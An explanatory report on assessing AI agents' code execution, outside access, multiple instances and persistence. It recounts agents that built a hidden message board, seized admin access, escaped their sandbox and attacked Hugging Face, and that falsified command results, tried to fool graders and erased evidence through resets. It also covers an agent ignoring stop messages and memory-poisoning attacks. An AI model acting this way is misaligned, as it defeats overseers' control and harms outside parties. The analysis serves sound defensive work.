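Here *N* is the number of active systems and d*N*/d*t* is how fast that number changes. During an interval of length τ, each system tries to add others and succeeds with probability *q*. Each success adds κ systems on average, and a fraction μ of the existing systems disappears. The population grows if κ*q* exceeds μ. If the systems work independently, this condition does not depend on the population's starting size.

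Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the systems work together on one attempt, so that a larger population is more likely to succeed. A small population may then shrink while a large one of the same model grows. In their example, a population needs about 463 members to succeed often enough to make up for its losses. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale.

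The figure of 463 is an illustration rather than an estimate. It depends heavily on how quickly the chance of failure falls as the group grows, and Crawley and Tanaka chose that rate for their example. If the benefit of collaboration is twice as strong, their formula gives a threshold of about 86, and if it is half as strong, about 13,400. They also make growth easier by assuming that one joint success lets every member add new systems, that machines never run out and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.

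Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and measuring how the group's abilities change. This advice doesn't depend on the exact threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published multi-agent results for cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current populations are near a threshold, but nobody has the measurements to rule it out.

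### Finding every copy

To stop a population of copies, investigators have to find all of them. If there are 100 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On average they miss one. For a 95% chance of finding all 100, they would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each one.

| Copies | Chance of finding all of them at 99% each |
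|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |

The searches would not be fully independent in practice. If every copy used the same files and settings, finding one would show investigators what to look for and might lead them to the rest, but a method that missed one might also miss them all. Palisade's copies differed because the agents chose different ways to move the weights and different settings for each installation. Large transfers and heavy use of graphics processors can reveal a copy, but both are routine at companies that work with AI.

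A missed copy matters most if the conditions that let the population grow have not changed, because it can then start the process again. A cleanup therefore also has to fix the flaws and cancel the accounts that the copies used. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends a circuit breaker for accidental cases. This would work for subagents, because they all depend on one harness, but self-replicated copies have no shared switch.

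*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that on the open internet no central party has the standing to enforce a shutdown across many deployments. Even finding out who runs an agent can be difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### What many instances do to supervision

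A company can lose track of its agents even if none of them copies itself. If each agent proposes ten changes an hour and a reviewer can check twelve, the reviewer can keep up with one agent but can check only 6% of the changes from 20. Using more instances also makes a rare failure more likely within a single job. If unwanted deletions happen once per thousand runs, a job that uses 100 instances has nearly a 10% chance of at least one, assuming that the failures are independent.

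Teams of agents also behave differently from a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

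With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, or 16 or 17 more missed patients among the 28 with sepsis in the test group. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A supervisor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

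Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they noticed one. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, these behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

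The problem is awkward to fix because a supervisor usually wants a subagent to keep to its assigned part. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought teams close to the single agents' scores in most cases, but it concentrates access in one instance, which needs the closest supervision. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

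Coordination is harder still when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios involved shared resources, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In the budget scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent.

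Some of the failures would mislead a supervisor. As teams in the budget scenarios grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A lack of alarms from such a team may only mean that most of its agents are idle. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without agreement, about four to seven times per run, while the Opus 5 agents never did. An operator who finds a stopped job may therefore need to work out which agent stopped it.

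Messages also arrived too late. In scenarios about group orders and bookings, one user's request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's context before the order in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction to stop could be delayed in the same way if the harness delivers it as an ordinary message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although a lead helped in the budget scenarios.

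These experiments measure how well groups serve their users, not whether people can control them. They also show how much a supervisor would have to read. Opus 5 teams processed about 3.4 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in a single run of 74 of the scenarios, or roughly 46 million per scenario. Much of that is probably the same text read repeatedly, but no reviewer could follow such a team by reading its full record.

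### Assessing a request for more instances

When the billing company's form includes a request for "the right to start subagents", the assessor should find out how many could run at once. A limit for each agent may not limit the total. If every agent, including each subagent, may start five subagents, three levels produce 155 subagents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hard limits on the rate of actions and on total resource use, set for each agent or for a whole group working together. The company should choose a limit for the group and have the harness enforce it.

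The assessor should then look for ways to start instances outside the harness. The company's agent has a terminal and a cloud key that covers the whole account, so it might launch a second agent from the terminal or rent a machine to run an open-weight model. The company could replace the key with one that can restart the test server but can't create machines. It should also ask its cloud and AI providers to enforce spending limits and alert it when a new machine or key appears.

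The harness should record what started each instance, which credentials it holds and where it runs, in a log that no instance can edit. In an emergency, the operator should block new starts before ending running instances. Otherwise an agent might start a replacement for a subagent that appears to have failed.

The company should test the team at the size it plans to use, with a fault that spans several subagents' parts of the job. If no instance reports the fault, adding more reviewers from the same team may not help. An agent or a person needs to be responsible for the whole result and have the authority to hold it back.

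## Assessing persistence across sessions

The last item on the billing company's approval form is a memory file with notes for the next session. To judge whether it is as harmless as it looks, an assessor has to work out what remains of an agent after somebody stops it.

A stateless model keeps nothing between sessions, so a malicious document it reads in one session does not affect its answers in later ones unless someone sends the document again. An operator who suspects a problem can start a new conversation.

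Ending an agent's session clears the model's working text in the same way. But the harness, other computer systems and sometimes the developer's training process may have kept part of what happened, and later sessions start from there. Four things can carry state forward:

| What carries over | How an operator finds it | How an operator clears it |
|---|---|---|
| The history of a long run, including summaries of its earlier parts | Save the full record where the agent can't edit it, and look for unusually long runs | End the run and restart from the original instructions |
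| Stored memory, such as notes and preferences that the harness loads into later sessions | Read the entries and check which session wrote each one | Delete the bad entry and any later entries based on it, or restore an earlier copy |
| Things left in the world: files, accounts, scheduled jobs and live credentials | Compare each system with a list made before the run, and ask outside services what they hold | Remove each item, and have the issuer cancel each credential |
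| Habits a model learned when its developer trained it on earlier runs | Give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare their behaviour | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |

A long run belongs in the table even though it is a single session, because it can last for days, and by the end the agent may be working from a summary that no person has read.

### Long effort within one run

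An agent that gets stuck can report the problem or keep trying. If it keeps trying, its working text fills with failed attempts, and it may run out of permitted methods before it runs out of prohibited ones.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI compared the tasks its agents had received with those they discussed on a message board they had made out of its package store. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into practice software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before.

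OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when they were allowed more reasoning effort, meaning more text to think in before answering. Some of the test's limits were far higher than those in OpenAI's commercial products. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to methods outside the rules.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators drew on about 1,300 of the agents' records and concluded that an impossible task drives an agent to look widely for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, yet models had solved all but 22% of the tasks. OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct answer however the agent got it, so some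 of the "solved" tasks may have been impossible ones that a model got around.

An agent that works for longer has more time to come across an opportunity, so the figures don't show that long effort changes its inclinations. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any given hour, it has a 21% chance of finding it within a day and a 52% chance within three days, even if its inclinations stay the same. Difficult tasks also take longer, which makes the effects of difficulty and time hard to separate.

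The remedy for a deployer is much the same either way. Suppose nearly all of the billing agent's successful repairs take less than two hours. A run in its tenth hour is then probably stuck on something it can't fix with its current access, and a person should look at it. A time limit that the company set to save money also works as a safety control.

An agent's project can continue after its run ends. METR describes an agent that compressed its notes and passed them to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent skipped a check that the first had already made and went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents.

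### Instructions that disappear from a summary

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a run's history approaches that limit, the harness usually has the model summarize it, discards the history and continues the run from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, nothing in the agent's context window shows that it is missing.

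This apparently happened to the OpenClaw agent that began bulk-deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who reported the incident in February 2026. In the posts that Willison reproduces, she explains that she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Her screenshots show three messages telling it to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept issuing commands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she reportedly had to end the program on the computer running it.

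These accounts agree, but they all rest on Yue's own posts, and she wasn't certain of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed something. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored three new messages.

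Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox and an instruction like Yue's. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent it a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction survived compaction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

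Repeating the instruction in the first message after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the job description to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent's task conflicted with the instruction.

Stronger models also leave rules out of their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, although the agents were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule seldom comes back. The choice of model matters a great deal, since summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out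 0.5 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover an instruction about what to build by reading its own files, because the half-built feature is there, but nothing in the files shows that it was told not to touch a folder.

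Testing the finished work may not reveal the loss. Two of the models scored almost the same regardless of how often the harness summarised. A lost rule also doesn't explain every violation, because the agents that cheated in Salle and colleagues' runs had started before the first summary. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also have little reason to write it down.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction removes from rules that remain in a long text but lose their influence. The second happened with Mythos 5, when a reminder became much less effective within three turns. The paper also describes an attack in which an outsider influences the compaction summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to use compaction to hide evidence of cheating from the automatic grader, but they failed because they could not reach the logs that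 graders and monitors read.

One remedy is to store rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy out any standing rule and attach the list to the summary. This method preserved over 90% of rules, while the ordinary summaries they tested kept 17% on average. An agent can still break a rule that is available to it, but Yue's agent could not have deleted anything if its account had lacked permission to.

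### False and planted memories

Stored memory can also contain entries that should not have been saved. After a session, the harness or the model selects what to keep, and a sentence from a stranger's email may become an entry about the user's preferences. In the agent's notes, that sentence looks like an established fact and is no longer recognizable as a stranger's request.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how far one such text can spread. They planted it once, in something the agent read during the first task of a sequence, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Each later task began with a fresh context, so the text could influence the agent only through memory. The main experiment used GPT-5.6-Luna, five open-source memory systems and 93 sequences containing 802 tasks. They also searched automatically for more effective wording.

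| Memory system | Stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it changed | Later tasks changed with the improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so the systems differed mostly in what they later retrieved and whether the agent acted on it.

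The planted text also spread within memory. When an agent acted on it, the harness could save a record of that action, which then looked like a precedent. Among later tasks in A-MEM that retrieved the planted text, 40% retrieved an entry that a later session had created or altered, and 63% did with the improved wording. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies behind, so an operator needs to know which entries each session read and wrote.

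A full memory offered some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and mixed different kinds of task, the improved text changed at most 5% of later tasks, and none in Letta. With Memora, it still changed at least one later task in 45% of sequences. A newly deployed agent is probably more exposed than an established one because it has little else in its memory.

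Models differ widely in how often they store false information, and a model that rarely stores it may still act on it once it is in memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false claims about a user in documents to try to change what an agent would do later. GPT-5.5 stored 92% of them when it controlled its own memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 7%. Once a false memory was in the agent's context, all six models tested acted on it in 60–89% of related tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 60%.

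Warnings in the instructions helped unevenly. One carefully tuned warning reduced the share of false memories about preferences and behaviour that the model Kimi-K2.6 stored from 95% to 6%, but the share rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning.

Storing memory in a form that is harder to poison can also make it harder for a person to check. *MemPoison* (2026) found that planted text corrupted the behaviour of ten undefended agents in 55–67% of cases. Memory kept as intact records was the most vulnerable, though it is also the easiest to check. Summarising the records, or breaking them into separate facts, weakened the planted text, but summarising also loses the owner's safety instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a related tradeoff, in which agents that save and load memories more freely to do better on long tasks are easier to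 poison.

### How one bad entry adds up

An agent's memory can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose the billing company's agent misreads a log and notes that invoices marked "duplicate" are safe to delete. The harness loads the note at the start of every later session. If the agent runs 600 sessions in the following month and acts on the note in 20% of them, it makes about 120 wrong deletions, whereas a stateless model that made the same mistake would give one bad answer to one reader.

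That comparison assumes the mistake has already happened. To include how often mistakes occur, suppose a stateless model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 requests and an agent writes a bad note once in 1,000 sessions. Over *N* requests, the stateless model gives *N*/1,000 bad answers on average. A bad note can affect every later session, and *N* sessions contain *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later session. Multiplying the number of pairs by 1/1,000 and by 20% gives the agent's expected number of wrong actions.

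| Requests or sessions | Bad answers from a stateless model | Wrong actions caused by bad notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 36 |

Doubling the period doubles the stateless model's errors but roughly quadruples the errors caused by memory. If someone checks the notes every 100 sessions and removes the bad ones, the expected number of wrong actions over 600 sessions falls from 36 to about six.

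The rates are invented, although 20% is close to the highest share of later tasks that Yang and colleagues' original text changed. The calculation leaves out two opposing effects they observed. Bad entries can produce more bad entries, but they also tend to lose influence as the memory fills up.

### Things left in the world

An agent's memory file is in a known place, but other things it leaves behind may be anywhere it had access to, and some keep working after the agent has stopped. For example, some of OpenAI's agents set up automatic triggers that would send information back to the other agents after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running.

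Resetting an agent doesn't remove what it has left outside its own memory. According to METR, container resets returned each agent to an earlier point in its memory but left its messages to other agents in place. The resets also erased recent activity from the agent's record, and some agents tried to trigger a reset for that reason. An operator who resets a misbehaving agent may therefore lose evidence of what it did without undoing the effects, so it is better to copy the record first.

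In its cleanup on 20 July 2026, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of containers. It also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster of computers, because there could still be items that staff had not found.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. They could create new credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep a program running in the store. A search for suspicious programs could therefore have missed this route, but replacing the key would have closed it.

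The operator can search its own systems but needs help to search anyone else's. UK AISI needed such help with GitHub, where later agents had reused accounts left by earlier ones. For the billing agent, the company should record the accounts, keys and scheduled jobs on each system before the first run and check for changes afterwards. The check is much easier if the agent has its own identity. Credentials that expire after a few hours limit the damage from any the search misses.

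### Habits learned in training

Developers produce a model's next version by changing its weights, and training by reward reinforces whatever worked in earlier runs. A trick that worked in one run can therefore reappear in agents that never encountered it, even though the weights contain no readable record of that run.

OpenAI believes something like this contributed to the break-in. Since May, its agents had been leaving each other messages in the package store during training. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with an empty one, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the new store by a different method. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the old messages were still in place.

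OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes and worked out that they could collaborate. Training then reinforced the habit, even in tasks where the official collaboration tool was switched off. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

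This is plausible, but OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea more evident to the agents, and it doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the board. Agents might also have come up with the idea again because they faced the same obstacle with the same tools. METR found that two boards appeared about five hours apart, and the agent behind the second, larger one did not know about the first. Both explanations fit this finding, and under either one, emptying the store could not have been enough.

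Learned behavior in the weights is the hardest kind of state to clear. OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that had seen little use. It moved the weights into restricted storage.

A deployer who rents a model can't inspect what the model learned or which runs it learned from, but can repeat a fixed set of tasks, including some impossible ones, whenever the provider changes the version. A company that trains a model on its own agents' successful runs has more control, but it is also responsible for checking how each run succeeded before adding it to the training data. If some of those runs succeeded by getting around a permission, training on them will teach the next version to do the same.

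### What persistence is worth, and what can be inspected

An operator could avoid much of this by deleting everything after each session, but the agent would then be much less useful. A single run on the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can take in at once. Without saved progress, an agent would have to abandon such a task or keep restarting it. It would also repeat last night's failed repair, because it would have no record of the failure.

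Some persistent state improves supervision. A file of standing rules that the harness adds to every session is more dependable than an instruction somewhere in an old conversation. Notes on unfinished work help a person take over when the agent stops. The useful distinction is whether people can read and correct the state.

Plain-text notes and summaries are the easiest to inspect, because a person can read exactly what the agent will read. A searchable database is harder to inspect. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, the database contained the planted text word for word, but a search returned only facts that omitted it. An operator who only asks the agent what it remembers could miss such an entry, and should read the stored records directly. Operators can list files and accounts, at least on their own systems. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to find a particular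 habit and remove it.

The billing company can therefore allow the memory file under these conditions. The notes should be in plain text, and each entry should include its date, session and source so that a reviewer can see which entries came from a customer's email. Entries should expire unless somebody renews them, and the company should keep earlier versions of the file so that it can restore them. The safety rules should be in a separate file that the agent can read but not change, and the harness should add that file to the context again after every summary.

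When the agent starts behaving oddly, the company can give the same task to two new sessions in a test environment, one with the notes and one without, and repeat the comparison a few times. If only the sessions with notes go wrong, the problem is probably in the notes. If both kinds go wrong, deleting the notes won't help, and the company should check the agent's instructions, what earlier sessions left on its systems, and the model itself.

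## Assessing the capabilities together and ranking them

Every permission on the billing company's form now has conditions, and each condition assumes that the agent can't use another permission to get around it. An agent with a terminal, for example, may be able to start instances that don't count toward the cap on subagents. A reviewer who reads the whole memory file can still miss notes that the agent left in the package store.

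### How one capability provides another

An agent that can run code can often gain the other three capabilities, because a program can contact a service, launch another agent or schedule a job for next week. Access to outside services gives the agent more code, credentials and machines. Extra instances give it more attempts at a problem, and somewhere to keep its findings if an operator wipes its memory. Persistence lets a later run start where an earlier one stopped.

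One capability can also remove the check on another. A time limit on a run achieves little if the agent has already handed its notes to another instance. Reviewing agents one at a time fails when several of them divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

Suppose a shared service has a flaw that one run in 10,000 would find, independently of the others. An assessor who tests an agent 100 times has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the company starts 20,000 runs, there is about an 86% chance that at least one finds the flaw, and on average two will. Information about the flaw stays within those runs if the agents can't communicate, but it might reach all 20,000 if one of them can leave a note where the others will read it. Separate assessments would cover the flaw, the number of runs and the note, but the danger only becomes clear when someone considers them together.

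Four capabilities make six pairs, so an assessor can check them all. For each pair, the assessor asks whether either capability could provide the other or get around a limit on it. For the billing company's agent, the terminal and the package store deserve the closest look, because code written in the terminal can reach the live billing servers through the store overnight.

| Capability | See | Stop | Undo | Boundary |
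|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | The log shows commands but may omit their effects | Programs may keep running after the agent stops | The operator can restore its own machines from a backup the agent can't reach | As strong as the sandbox and every service it connects to |
| Outside services | The operator sees requests and replies, but not what happens in between | A request already sent goes through, and credentials work until the issuer cancels them | Only the service's owner can, if anyone can | Extends to computers that other people own |
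| Other instances | The record is too long to read, and some instances may not appear in it | The operator has to find every instance | Later changes may depend on earlier ones by other agents | Extends to any machine where an instance can run |
| Persistence | Plain notes are easy to read; habits in the weights are not | Effects continue after the agent ends | Someone must remove each item and whatever later sessions built on it | Extends to later sessions and other agents |

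These entries describe each capability alone, but a combination can be worse than any single capability. If an agent runs code on another company's server, for example, the operator can't restore that server and may have no record of what the code did.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 combined all four capabilities, although OpenAI had deliberately given the agents little more than code execution. Each agent had a terminal in its own sandbox and no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. They could contact only a few services, including a package store that many of them used with the same login. OpenAI has published a technical report on what followed. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated part of the incident together.

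On 8 May, during training, an agent was given the impossible task of completing a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, leaving a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. By 13 May, others were finding such notes and adding their own. The login for installing packages also let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break in. This gave the agents persistence and contact with other instances, and their supervisors could no longer keep runs separate. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access at about that time, but the store stayed in use.

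On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of breaking into practice software, made themselves administrators of the store and created an account that would outlast their run. Code execution had let them turn limited access to the store into control of it. A monitoring alert led staff to the run the next day. Staff recognised that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but those on call advised that the run could continue. For over a week, the agents controlled a service that was part of their own boundary. Their traffic brought the store down on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered the takeover while repairing it. OpenAI replaced the store, withdrew the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw. By its own account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the significance of the message board.

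Testing resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, and by the next day some had found another way onto the internet. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the new store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One tried to reach the internet directly, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, it used the package store instead. Agents also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, though they did not breach Modal's own platform. The boundary no longer contained the agents, and supervisors had no complete record of what they did outside it.

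The agents attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how their answers would be graded. They could already produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they looked for information about the grader, which many hoped to find at Hugging Face.

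On 10 July an agent found 14 working logins belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal information, and that afternoon one ran its own commands on the company's live systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

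By this stage the agents were using all four capabilities at once. They ran code on other people's machines, shared logins through the board and continued one another's work. OpenAI could have ended their runs at any time, but it did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It had to replace credentials that the agents had taken, and nobody could reverse the exposure of the private data they had read.

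On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. Some used keys left over from earlier runs to regain control of the store. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm earlier that day. OpenAI does not report any interference with the tool, but its supervisors nearly lost their means of seeing what the agents did.

### How the agents worked together

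METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One that had inherited another's notes sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. It had others recruit agents that were running low on budget to take part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. Some agreed because the results would help the rest. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign important messages cryptographically. But the agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

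Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked environment. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting the behaviour to people, and none of them reported it.

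In at least 96 of the records, an agent had falsified the result of a command, usually as a small test of how to deceive the automatic grader. OpenAI found that its agents never altered the logs themselves. The two findings may be compatible if the logs accurately recorded false results, but a supervisor who read such a log would still be misled.

### What the investigators could examine

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of events in May and of the attack on OpenAI's own systems therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR acknowledges that the investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. Nor did it cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider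 pattern.

The investigators could not run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not do the most useful experiment, which is to repeat the situation with one thing changed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

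The investigators spent most of that access reading records, which were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had itself powered about 5% of the agents. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the agents' motives, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack as seeking information about the grader or access to it, but nobody checked those labels in detail.

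### Removing one capability at a time

An assessor can compare the capabilities by imagining the agent without each one in turn and asking which stages of the incident would still have happened. "Outside services" here means anything outside the sandbox, including the package store that OpenAI ran itself.

| Stage | No code execution | No outside services | One agent at a time | Everything wiped after each run |
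|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in the store, May | Harder | Fails | Later agents still find the notes | Only agents running together can communicate |
| Takeover of the store, June | Fails | Fails | Possible, but slower | Lasts until the run ends |
| Internet access, 8–9 July | Fails | Fails | Continues | Continues |
| Hugging Face, 10–13 July | Fails | Fails | Possible, but smaller | Continues, because runs overlapped for days |
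| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Fails | Fails | Possible | The route through old keys fails |

The evidence is best for outside services. On 9 July an agent with full control of its virtual machine could not reach the internet until it went through the package store. OpenAI responded by first blocking all outgoing connections from these environments and later removing the store from them. Removing the store alone would not have prevented the misuse in May, when some agents exploited a separate service that supplied web pages.

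Without code execution, almost every stage fails, but ExploitGym also can't be run, because it tests whether a model can write programs that break into software. A fixed tool for installing packages might not have prevented the message board, because METR found that agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed for installation.

The importance of the number of agents is harder to judge. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to an instance of its research model. METR traces important steps to different agents that shared results on the board, and believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Traffic on the board fell, but agents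 still downloaded Hugging Face's private code the next day. The size of the group may have helped the agents break in, but a smaller group could still do serious damage afterwards.

OpenAI had in effect already removed persistence when it replaced the store, but the agents soon had a new message board. Agents can pool what they learn by telling others that are running at the same time or by saving it in a memory for later runs. Either is enough, so to prevent pooling, OpenAI would have had to remove both the memory and the agents' ability to run at the same time.

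This test covers only the route the agents took. They found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one, so they might also have found a way around a missing capability.

### Four rankings

People who rank code execution first argue that an agent can use it to create the other capabilities. The incident supports this argument, since the agents started with a terminal and a package store and set up their own message board, internet access and administrator accounts. But an agent that controlled its whole virtual machine remained harmless to outsiders as long as the network controls held. And operators often can't remove code execution without giving up the work they want the agent to do.

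The case for ranking outside access first is that it makes harm irreversible. The incident fits this ranking better, because removing outside services would have broken every stage of it while still letting the agents write and run programs against their practice targets. But the ranking works only if it covers everything an agent can reach. OpenAI had granted these agents no direct internet access, so a ranking based on granted permissions would have scored them low.

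Anyone most concerned about losing the ability to stop an agent from one place would rank replication first. The incident offers little direct support for this ranking. People started all the agents, OpenAI mentions no copying of model weights, and staff could shut the models down because they ran on OpenAI's computers. But the agents controlled machines at two other companies' premises or in their cloud accounts for days. If they had set up a working copy of another model there, shutting down OpenAI's models would not have stopped it.

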